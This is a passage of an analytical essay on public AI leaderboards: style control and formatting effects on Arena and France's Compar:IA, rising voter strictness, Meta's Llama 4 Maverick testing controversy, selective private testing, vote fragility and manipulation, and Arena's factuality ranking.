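Two studies from autumn 2026 examine how members of the public vote. One measures how formatting, length and vocabulary are associated with winning on a French government website. The other finds that Arena's voters became harder to satisfy between 2023 and 2024, even when judging the same models.

### How style control works

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model explains each vote by the strengths of the two models. Style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced on Arena, adds the differences in style between the two answers:

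log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + w₁ × difference in length + w₂ × difference in bold text + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths and the weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) together from the same votes, but the ranking uses only the strengths.

Suppose A's answer is longer than B's in 80 of 100 battles and shorter in the other 20, always by the same margin. A wins 64% of the battles in which its answer is longer and 50% of the others.

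| Battles | A wins | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 64% | 100 |
| A's answer is shorter | 50% | 0 |
| All battles, unadjusted | 61% | 79 |
| With the effect of length removed | 57% | 50 |

The first two rows fit only if A is 50 points stronger than B and the longer answer gets a 50-point bonus. A then leads by 100 points when its answer is longer, and the two tie when B's is longer. If a third model, C, writes answers as long as B's and is 60 points ahead of B, A ranks above C before the adjustment, with 79 points to 60, but below it afterward, with 50 to 60.

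LMSYS measured each style difference between two answers as a share of their combined total, because 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. In its 2024 data, being longer by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference, gave an answer an advantage of about 43 points. Lists, headers and bold text were worth only three to five points each. When LMSYS did not adjust for length, the figure for lists rose to 19, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Adjusting for both length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

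Arena's *Sentiment Control* later adjusted scores for emoji and tone as well. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and adjusting for this lowered Grok 3's rank and raised Claude 3.7's. The style weights don't carry over to every kind of question. In August 2025, Arena made the unadjusted scores the default for AI search because style affected votes differently there.

### The French votes

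Compar:IA is a voting site that the French culture ministry and the state's digital directorate opened in October 2024. Its blind battles work like Arena's. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that visitors need no account and are not paid, and that schools and universities use the site widely. Law and health each account for only about 3% of prompts. The voters count as lay voters, and many may be students.

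In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, across 116 models. They measured each answer as it stood when the person voted, because about one conversation in nine continued afterwards. Zilinskas works on the site.

Besides formatting and length, they measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. For vocabulary, they counted the different words in each 50-word stretch and averaged the counts over the whole answer. Counting over the whole text would make long answers look repetitive, because common words recur.

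The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All the estimates account for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Each formatting feature alone | All formatting features together | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27% | +19% | +11% |
| Headers | +22% | +9% | +7% |
| Lists | +17% | +7% | +2% |
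| Emoji | +9% | +4% | +3% |
| Code blocks | +5% | +1% | +2% |
| Length | | | +8% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +17% |

The figures for formatting shrink from left to right because the features often occur together. A long answer usually has more headers, lists and bold text, so the figure for any feature tested alone partly reflects the others. The last column also uses about 7% fewer votes and limits the influence of extreme differences, but neither explains much of the fall for bold. Bold text and varied vocabulary kept the clearest links with winning. The estimates for lists and length depend much more on what else is in the equation.

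An 11% increase in the odds is modest. It raises a model's share of decisive votes against an equally strong rival from 50% to 52.6%. But a model that uses more bold than most of its rivals has this advantage in many battles, so its score can rise noticeably.

### What remains after accounting for the model

If a popular model uses a lot of bold text, bold will seem to win votes even if voters don't care about it. When Zilinskas and colleagues didn't account for which model wrote each answer, they estimated that bold raised the odds of winning by 29% and varied vocabulary raised them by 32%. These estimates fell to 11% and 17% when they gave each model its own strength score, so differences between models explained much of the original pattern.

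The remaining figures depend on how often a model wins when its answers differ from its usual style. A model that uses a lot of bold in every answer gets no extra credit for it, but the weight for bold goes up if the model wins more often than usual when it uses more bold than usual.

This is still not the effect of adding bold to a finished answer, because a model may use more bold on questions with several parts and may also be good at those questions. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading the figures as cause and effect.

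### Which models moved

Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and Mistral Large fell 33. Among the models that write more concisely, GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose 34.

Compar:IA's public ranking has its own version of style control, which changed the top of the ranking even more. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

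Such jumps look large partly because many models have similar scores, so a few points can move a model many places. Adjusting for formatting alone reversed the expected winner in only 5.3% of the battles that people had voted on. For someone choosing between two models, the change in their expected win rate is more useful than the change in rank.

### Whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate

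GPT-5.3 may seem more plausible in first place than in 47th because of what people already believe about the model. For an independent check, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't use public votes. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks. For the 38 models they could match, its correlation with the ranking was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for everything.

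The formatting adjustment reduced the correlation with all seven tests. If the tests were independent and the adjustment made no real difference, all seven correlations would move in the same direction about one time in 64. But the tests share many of the same models, so they provide much less evidence than seven independent results would. No single drop was clearly larger than chance could produce. The comparison with the Epoch index also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose jumps most need explaining.

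The results provide no evidence that style control brings the ranking closer to ability. They also provide little evidence about which ranking is better for office work, because the tests include difficult science questions and advanced mathematics, while a client reading a report also cares about whether it is easy to follow.

### Bias or part of the job

In the worked example, adjusting for length cut A's lead from 79 points to 50. If voters chose A's longer answers only because they looked thorough, the adjustment correctly removed a 29-point bias. But if those answers covered more of the question, the 29 points reflected useful work and the adjusted score underrates A.

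Some of the French results suggest that readers reward style when it serves a purpose. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13% on coding requests but lowered them by 6% on writing requests. Extra length raised the odds by 45% among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones, as you would expect if short answers often leave something out. However, Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests using a keyword list whose accuracy they had not checked.

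Other results fit the idea that voters rely on appearances when they have little other information. Bold text raised a model's odds of winning by 16% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3% when they voted after several and had seen the models answer follow-up questions. But people choose whether to continue, and those who do may ask harder questions or read more carefully, which could also explain the difference.

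Bold text also seems to matter more in some subjects than in others. When the equation included only formatting, bold raised the odds of winning by 44% for law and 36% for health, compared with 17% for business. Lawyers and doctors may need to find the key point quickly, or lay voters may find legal and health content harder to judge and choose by layout instead. The estimates for smaller subjects are imprecise, so the order could change with more data.

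More votes of the same kind would make the estimated weight for length more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of it reflects quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem on which one model explains its steps. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better, so length and quality rise together in every such battle. The weight may then overstate how much voters like long answers. If models tend to ramble when they don't know the answer, the weight will instead understate how much voters like length.

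An experiment that showed voters the same answers with and without formatting could separate the two. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one in September 2026. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* had crowd workers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. Because Wu and Aji knew what was wrong with each answer, they could see which flaws lost it votes. SciArena instead removed the formatting before researchers voted.

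Whether an attractive layout should count depends on how the answer will be used, so no experiment can settle it. A consultant who sends the answer straight to a client has good reason to count it. A lawyer who pastes the text into the firm's own template has less reason to, and might prefer a ranking adjusted for formatting but not for length, since length often reflects how much an answer covers. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. Compar:IA lets visitors switch between them but shows the adjusted one by default.

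### Voters who became harder to satisfy

Tastes in style seem to change slowly. LMArena found that the style weights in its 2025 data were fairly stable over time. But the standard for an acceptable answer rose quickly.

Chen and colleagues measured this using Arena's "both are bad" button. They studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that should not have changed, because each model was either a dated version or had weights that anyone could download. They compared votes on each pair only with votes on the same pair at other times, so the arrival of better or worse models could not affect the result.

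The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The site-wide share hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, although a typical model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month. The effects of better models and stricter voters roughly cancelled out, so the site-wide share alone doesn't show how much AI improved.

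The order of the models was much steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model of a pair won about two thirds of decisive votes. The estimated trend in that share was zero, and its total change was probably less than two points in either direction, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The trend in 2023 is less clear because the stronger model's share fell during the first months, when few people voted, but 92% of the votes came in 2024.

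Stricter voters can still change the scores without changing the order. The early Arena rule counted "both are bad" as a tie. Here is how 100 votes on the same pair might have looked at the beginning and end of such a period:

| | Stronger model wins | Weaker model wins | Tie | Both are bad | Stronger model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 70 points |
| August | 30 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 53 points |

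The stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes in both months, but its lead shrinks by 17 points because more votes count as ties. If Arena ignored every vote without a winner, the lead would be about 120 points in both months.

### Why the verdicts became harsher

The rise could have causes other than stricter voters. People might have asked harder questions, companies might have run the same models differently, or Arena might have changed its website. The voters themselves could also have changed, with enthusiasts voting first and sceptics later. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation by repeating the analysis while holding that factor as constant as the data allowed.

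| Possible cause | Votes compared | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| No further check | Same pair of models | 1.71 points |
| Harder questions | Adjusted for language, difficulty, length of prompt and follow-up questions | 1.57 |
| Harder questions | Only easy English prompts with one exchange | 1.30 |
| Models run differently | Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Only within periods between changes to the page's code | 1.03 |
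| Different voters | Same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Same voter and same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise appeared in every check. The smallest estimate is 60% of the main one, so other causes may have contributed, although some checks cover different models and months and are not directly comparable. The data include labels for each prompt, such as language and difficulty, but not its text, so the checks would not detect whether people had started asking questions that were harder in ways the labels don't capture.

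The evidence on individual voters is stronger, because a change in who votes can't explain why the same person becomes harsher. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in the same office. But for each month later that a newcomer arrived, their first recorded vote was also 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" on the same pair of models. These newcomers had no earlier votes on record, so they probably already had higher standards when they arrived.

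People may have voted more harshly over time because they got used to better AI. Chen and colleagues think this explanation fits the data, but they can't prove it. The models on Arena improved almost in a straight line over time, so their effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew steadily in those months. Seeing a strong model didn't make a person's next vote harsher, so any such effect must build up gradually. A "both are bad" vote also doesn't show whether the person wanted more from the answer or had read it more closely and found more mistakes.

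### Correcting the drift with unchanged models

If voters become stricter about all models at once, the results for unchanged models can show by how much. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes in one model's battles rises from 15% to 25% over six months, while the share in battles between other, unchanged models rises by nine points. Stricter voters would then account for nine of the ten points, leaving one for something else, such as a change in how the company runs the model.

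Chen and colleagues tried this correction on 18 unchanged models with many votes. Before the correction, 17 appeared to be getting worse, and the average rise was 1.40 percentage points a month. For each model, they subtracted the rise estimated from pairs that excluded it, which reduced the average to 0.19. Four models still showed a clear trend, three up and one down, so the correction works better for the group than for individual models.

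The method requires a site to keep some old models in its battles, even though most visitors would rather see new ones. Reusing complete saved answers would be a stricter test, because an unchanged model still writes new answers to new questions.

### What this means for tests of professional work

Arena's voters were members of the public judging short answers, and the data end in August 2024. Professionals who judge finished work may have steadier standards, especially if they follow written instructions. But people in many occupations have also got used to better AI since then, so rising standards could also affect a test in which they judge whether work is good enough.

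Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index decide whether an AI's work passes by comparing it with a freelancer's version. The comparison should help them keep a steady standard, but it may not be enough. If they have become stricter since 2025, the rise in the top score from 2.5% to 41.3% understates how much the agents improved. If growing strictness lowered the pass rate by one percentage point a month from now on, an agent that passed 41% of the projects in November 2026 would pass only 29% with identical work a year later.

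The developers could check whether evaluators' standards have changed by mixing old AI deliverables into each new round without telling the evaluators. So little of the 2025 work passed that it would be a poor test of whether evaluators had become stricter. Claude Fable 5's 38 accepted projects from July 2026 would be a better test, and some of its near misses would show whether evaluators had become more lenient.

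GDPval should be less affected, because its graders compare an AI's work with a professional's, and a grader who becomes stricter will probably find more faults in both. Its win-or-tie rate could still drift if graders changed how close in quality two deliverables must be to count as a tie. Reporting wins and ties separately would make such a drift easier to notice.

The stricter standard is the right one for deciding whether to use AI for a job, because it reflects what clients accept now. If clients in 2027 reject a slide deck that they would have accepted in 2026, a freelancer who delivers it won't get paid, even though the AI is as capable as before. Measuring AI's progress, however, requires holding the standard fixed.

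## Llama 4 Maverick and selective testing on Arena

AI companies can influence a public ranking before anyone votes, because they choose which version of a model to enter. In the best-known case, in April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena score that came from a different version of its model than the one it released.

### Two versions of one model

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 5 April. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave an Arena score of 1417 for what Meta called an "experimental chat version", which ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena had not yet ranked the downloadable version. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed that the two versions were the same.

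Arena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). That rank is less bad than it looks, since many models had nearly the same score and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ranked below some older models. But a company that chose Maverick for its second place would have got a different model from the one voters liked.

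Arena also published more than 2,000 of the battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. In them, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with a lot of emoji, while the released version was more concise. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena promised to update its rules.

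Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said the uneven quality users noticed came from services still adjusting their set-ups, and denied that Meta had trained on test questions. The set-up problems might explain some complaints about the released model, but not why Meta had entered a different one in Arena. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

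The votes were genuine, in that people preferred the experimental version's answers without knowing which model had written them. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered that version only from second place to fifth, so a reader who checked the adjusted ranking would still have thought Maverick was one of the best models available. Arena later found that the experimental version also lost places in an analysis that took emoji and tone into account. A reader could not have learned from any of these adjustments that the ranked model was different from the one available to use.

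### Private tests before release

Three and a half weeks of argument about Maverick would probably have ended there if researchers had not found that Meta had tested many other versions too. For Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*,

 the episode was one example of a wider problem. They combined several sources covering two million battles and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025, and concluded that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies.

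Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than competitors' models.

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous names. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected a sample of battles and counted the private models in it. They found 27 from Meta, all in the weeks before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 in total, including those in Arena's separate ranking for images. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

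Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, counting image models, which was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. These figures are evidence against the idea that Arena gave every large company special treatment. But in the same reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" in future that all developers could test several variants. Although the policy on private testing was public, it apparently didn't make clear that developers could test many versions at once, so some companies may not have known they could.

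### Why the best of ten looks too good

Suppose a company tests ten variants that are equally strong. Each measured score is a little too high or too low by chance, with a standard error of 10 points, which is about what 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would give. If the company publishes only the highest score, it will usually publish a lucky one:

expected score of the best variant = true score + d × standard error

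The factor d depends on the number of variants. For ten variants, it is 1.54, so the published score is about 15 points too high on average.

| Equally strong variants tested | Factor d | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A model that leads another by 15 points wins only 52% of the decisive votes between them, but 15 points can move a model up many places in a ranking as close as Arena's software ranking.

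New votes reduce the error because the variant's luck in the private test does not carry over to them. If the winning variant collects another 1,200 votes after its release and Arena pools them with the 1,200 from the private test, the expected overstatement falls to about 8 points. With 12,000 votes in total, it is under 2. Excluding the private test votes would remove it immediately.

Singh and colleagues put the advantage much higher. In one passage they estimate a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that their simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena's own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require the variants'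 measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance produces with 1,000 votes or more.

The variants may also differ in true strength. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this distinction and argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model. If the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10, the top-scoring variant will score about 34 points above the average variant, and only about 7 of those points will be due to luck.

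Arena is right that the other 27 points are not a statistical error, but they measure what voters like, which doesn't always make the work better. A company that tests 27 variants can learn which tone and layout win votes, and more votes won't remove that advantage because voters will keep liking that tone and layout. I think this matters more than the luck for someone choosing a model for legal or medical work.

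### Two identical models, 17 points apart

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four models ranked between them.

Arena answered that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This was correct, because each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, and two identical models measured that imprecisely will typically end up about 12 points apart. But the same noise lets a company gain from publishing selectively. A company that published only the better copy would have gained four places without improving its model.

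In a second test, two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant, though how strongly is very uncertain.

### Who gets the battles and the data

Arena also decides how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and only 3.3% for Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. Arena weights the votes to allow for this, but models that appear less often still have wider margins of error, and their developers see fewer prompts.

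Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 models with downloadable weights, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the correct share was 40.9%. The paper's two groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure, so the two sides mainly disagreed about which models to call open.

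The data could help a developer prepare for future votes, since people often ask the same things. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-exchange conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared word for word in January. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to it, whereas developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of their models' data.

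To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model, using different amounts of it in training. GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The last column shows the three copies' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
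|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena correctly objected that this gain was on a fixed test with an AI judge, not on Arena itself. AI judges can exaggerate the gaps between models, so the size of the gain with human voters is unknown. The experiment still gives good reason to think that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was superficial, because a model can get better at answering people's questions without learning more of the facts that a multiple-choice test covers.

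### Models that disappeared

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had in effect retired 205 of the 243 models by almost never showing them, although its official list included only 47. This affected 89% of fully open-source models, 88% of those with downloadable weights and 80% of proprietary ones. The groups differ much less than the total might suggest, and Arena has to retire some old models so that new ones get enough votes.

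Removing models can still distort the ranking if people's questions change. Suppose a model is weak at writing but strong at coding, and Arena retires it while most prompts are about writing. Its score will stay low even if most prompts are later about coding, and the scores of the models it lost to will stay too high. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four. They chose win rates that differed sharply between tasks, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how large it is on Arena.

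Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

### What the rules are now

In September 2025 Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model it had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has enough new votes, but the policy no longer specifies how many are enough. The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026.

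| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer, who can withdraw a variant during the test |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit; it depends on Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, but more battles for new and leading models |
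| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has therefore fully adopted only the last recommendation. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available, but only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

The policy is stricter about what happened in the Maverick case. A company that wants a score before its model is public must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must release it within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can be retested. But a company may still tune the model it releases to please Arena's voters.

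### Two votes out of 57,477

Even without private testing, the top places can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues changed Arena's leader from one version of GPT-4 to another by removing two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

In both votes, the second-placed version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model 400 points ahead of its opponent has a 91% chance of winning, so a loss lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent would. Even so, for a model with 5,000 battles against evenly matched opponents, removing two such losses would raise the score by only about a quarter of a point. The two versions of GPT-4 must therefore have been practically tied.

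Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other rankings:

| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert voters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

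Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's sturdier ranking to its 80 carefully written questions and its expert voters. They may be partly right, but MT-bench compared only six models, and a ranking with a clear leader will be hard to overturn whoever votes. The basketball result also shows that first place can be fragile even without careless voters.

### Deliberate manipulation

People can manipulate a ranking by adding votes as well as by removing them. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred manipulated votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Arena's ranking. Other researchers showed that blinding offers limited protection, because people can work out which model wrote an answer. Careless voting can also distort a ranking. In one study, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

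Researchers propose defences such as requiring people to sign in, limiting how often they can vote and detecting suspicious patterns. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting is statistically abnormal. It has also strengthened its filter for conversations in which people try to find out which model they are talking to. These conversations make up less than 4% of votes. Arena has not published how many manipulated votes these filters catch. Scale Showdown has a stronger defence because it allows each verified person only one account, but this makes it harder for the public to take part.

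### Who pays Arena

Arena earns money from the companies it ranks. It began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and by June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*). Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year. Customers pay for what they use, so Arena's income could fall quickly if a few large developers bought less.

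Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office. It raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, as reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

None of this shows that a customer has bought a better rank. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of the calculation. Earlier decisions are harder to check, such as how many variants a company may test, how often a model appears and when Arena retires it. A rule limiting private testing would restrict the companies that pay Arena. Paying developers also get detailed information about what voters liked, which could help them win more votes even if Arena treats every model alike.

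### Why small fields may be more exposed

Arena's rankings for fields such as law and medicine use only part of its votes, so luck affects them more. If a company tests ten equally strong variants with 3,000 votes each and picks the one with the highest score in a particular ranking, that variant's lead is due to luck.

| Ranking used to pick the variant | Votes per variant | Standard error | Expected overstatement |
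|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3,000 | 6 points | 10 points |
| A field with a third of the votes, like software | 1,000 | 11 | 17 |
| A field with 3% of the votes | 90 | 37 | 56 |

The last row applies only if the company picks the variant for its score in that field. If it picks the variant with the best overall score, the field score is also expected to be about 10 points too high, rather than 56. But the company can choose afterwards which ranking to advertise. With eight occupational rankings, it has a good chance of finding one in which its model scored too high by luck, even if it tested only one variant.

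The "preliminary" label may not help much for small fields. If Arena removed it after 1,000 new votes, a field with 3% of the votes would have gained only about 30. A small group of people could also change a small field's ranking with fewer votes than a large field's, and suspicious patterns would be harder to detect among so few.

Bold text seemed to sway Compar:IA's voters more on law and health than on business, so a model tuned to please voters, like the experimental Maverick, could do particularly well on law and health.

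This is a prediction, since Singh and colleagues' data end before Arena launched its occupational rankings. Companies also have less to gain from these rankings, because first place overall attracts far more attention than first place in law. That could change if law firms and hospitals begin to choose models by their occupational rankings.

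## Arena's factuality ranking and Agent Arena

Voters can miss errors even when nobody manipulates a ranking. A visitor with a legal question rarely looks up every rule mentioned in two answers before choosing between them. In 2026 Arena added two rankings that use evidence other than votes. Agent Arena, launched in June, ranks agents by what happens while they work on people's tasks. The factuality ranking, launched in July, combines votes with automated fact-checking.

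### Checking a battle for false claims

For the factuality ranking, Arena draws battles at random and splits each answer into separate claims. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. For example, it would keep a claim about the US president's age but not one about whether the president is doing a good job. Search agents, which are language models that look things up online, then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using claims it has already checked. If the adjustment works, about 80% of the claims rated 80% likely will be true.

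The answer with the higher average probability wins, and a wider gap gives it a larger share of the win:

A's share of the win = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b) / T))

Here a and b are the two averages, and T controls how much the gap between them counts. Arena chose T so that these results vary as much as human votes do.

Suppose someone asks how to challenge a dismissal from work. Answer A makes five checkable claims, with probabilities of 98%, 95%, 95%, 92% and 20%, which average 80%. Answer B makes two, with probabilities of 96% and 94%, which average 95%. If T is 0.15, A gets 27% of the win and B gets 73%. The visitor's own vote counts separately and may well go to A, which covers more.

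The average gives every claim the same weight. If A's doubtful claim is the deadline for filing a complaint, a reader who trusts it could lose the case, so B should win. If the doubtful claim is the year parliament passed the law, most readers would be better off with A.

Suppose B makes no checkable claims, perhaps because it only suggests seeing a lawyer. Arena records a tie if A's claims are true on the whole, as they probably are here, and a loss for A if they are false on the whole. If neither answer makes a checkable claim, only the human vote counts.

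An answer with no checkable claims can therefore never lose on factuality. A model could improve its factuality score by saying less, and Arena relies on human votes to penalise unhelpful answers.

### What a weight of 25% does

Arena fits one Bradley-Terry model to the votes and the factuality results together, with a default weight of 25% on factuality. With only two models, this is roughly a weighted average:

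combined win rate = 0.75 × share of the votes + 0.25 × share of the factuality wins

A model that gets 60% of the votes but only 40% of the factuality wins has a combined rate of 55%, and its lead falls from 70 points to 35. It would fall behind only if it got less than 20% of the factuality wins. A model with 52% of the votes would fall behind if it got less than 44% of them.

The adjustment therefore matters most among models that voters find almost equally good. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) says that a 25% weight keeps inaccurate models from scoring high. That is plausible when the top models are close, but a model with a large lead in votes could stay first despite many errors.

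The ranking is off by default, and visitors can't change the weight. Arena calls its fact-checking "very pedantic" and argues that people would only prefer a short, wholly true answer to a fuller, 90% true one when the stakes are extremely high. Stakes are often high in law and medicine, so a hospital or law firm might reasonably want a weight above 25%.

### Two million claims

By the launch, Arena had checked claims from about 130,000 battles in Text Arena and 40,000 in Search Arena, where models can search the web before answering.

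| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | More than 1.3 million | More than 700,000 |
| Battles with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average number of claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Share of claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

Even if 87% of claims are correct, many answers will contain errors. If each claim had an independent 13% chance of being false, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

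Web search seems to have raised accuracy by only two percentage points. But Arena automatically sends questions likely to need the web to Search Arena, so the two sets of questions differ, and the actual benefit could be larger.

Most of the top models lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply, and most open models fell less sharply.

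Newer models from nearly every developer scored higher with voters, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025. Accuracy barely changed at some companies, which a ranking based on votes alone would not have shown.

These results are from July 2026, and all of these developers except perhaps Baidu have since released newer models. OpenAI's advantage could come partly from its models making fewer claims. Arena's announcement does not name the models that do the checking, which matters because AI judges sometimes favour models from their own company.

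### Whether voters prefer correct answers

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' scores from votes and their scores for factuality, so a model's popularity is a poor predictor of its accuracy.

The correlation could be weak even if voters notice errors. A refusal contains no false claims, but voters have good reason to dislike it. A long answer with a mistake may still be more useful than a short, correct one, so voters might see the mistake and choose the long answer anyway. Random measurement error in either score also weakens the correlation.

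A more direct test would be to show lay and expert voters pairs of answers that are identical except for a serious error in one of them. SciArena's results on citations suggest that experts would choose the correct answer more often than lay voters would.

Arena also compared accuracy between fields. Models were most accurate in mathematics and reasonably accurate in software, medicine and science. They were least accurate in law and government, although the differences were slight. Laws vary between countries and change over time, which could cause errors by the models that write the answers, the models that check them, or both.

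Legal errors are a particular problem for a public ranking because most voters are probably not lawyers, judging by Scale's users. An employment lawyer would probably notice a wrong filing deadline, but someone who has just lost their job may be asking because they don't know the deadline. A high place in Arena's legal ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model gets the law right.

### What a web search can't check

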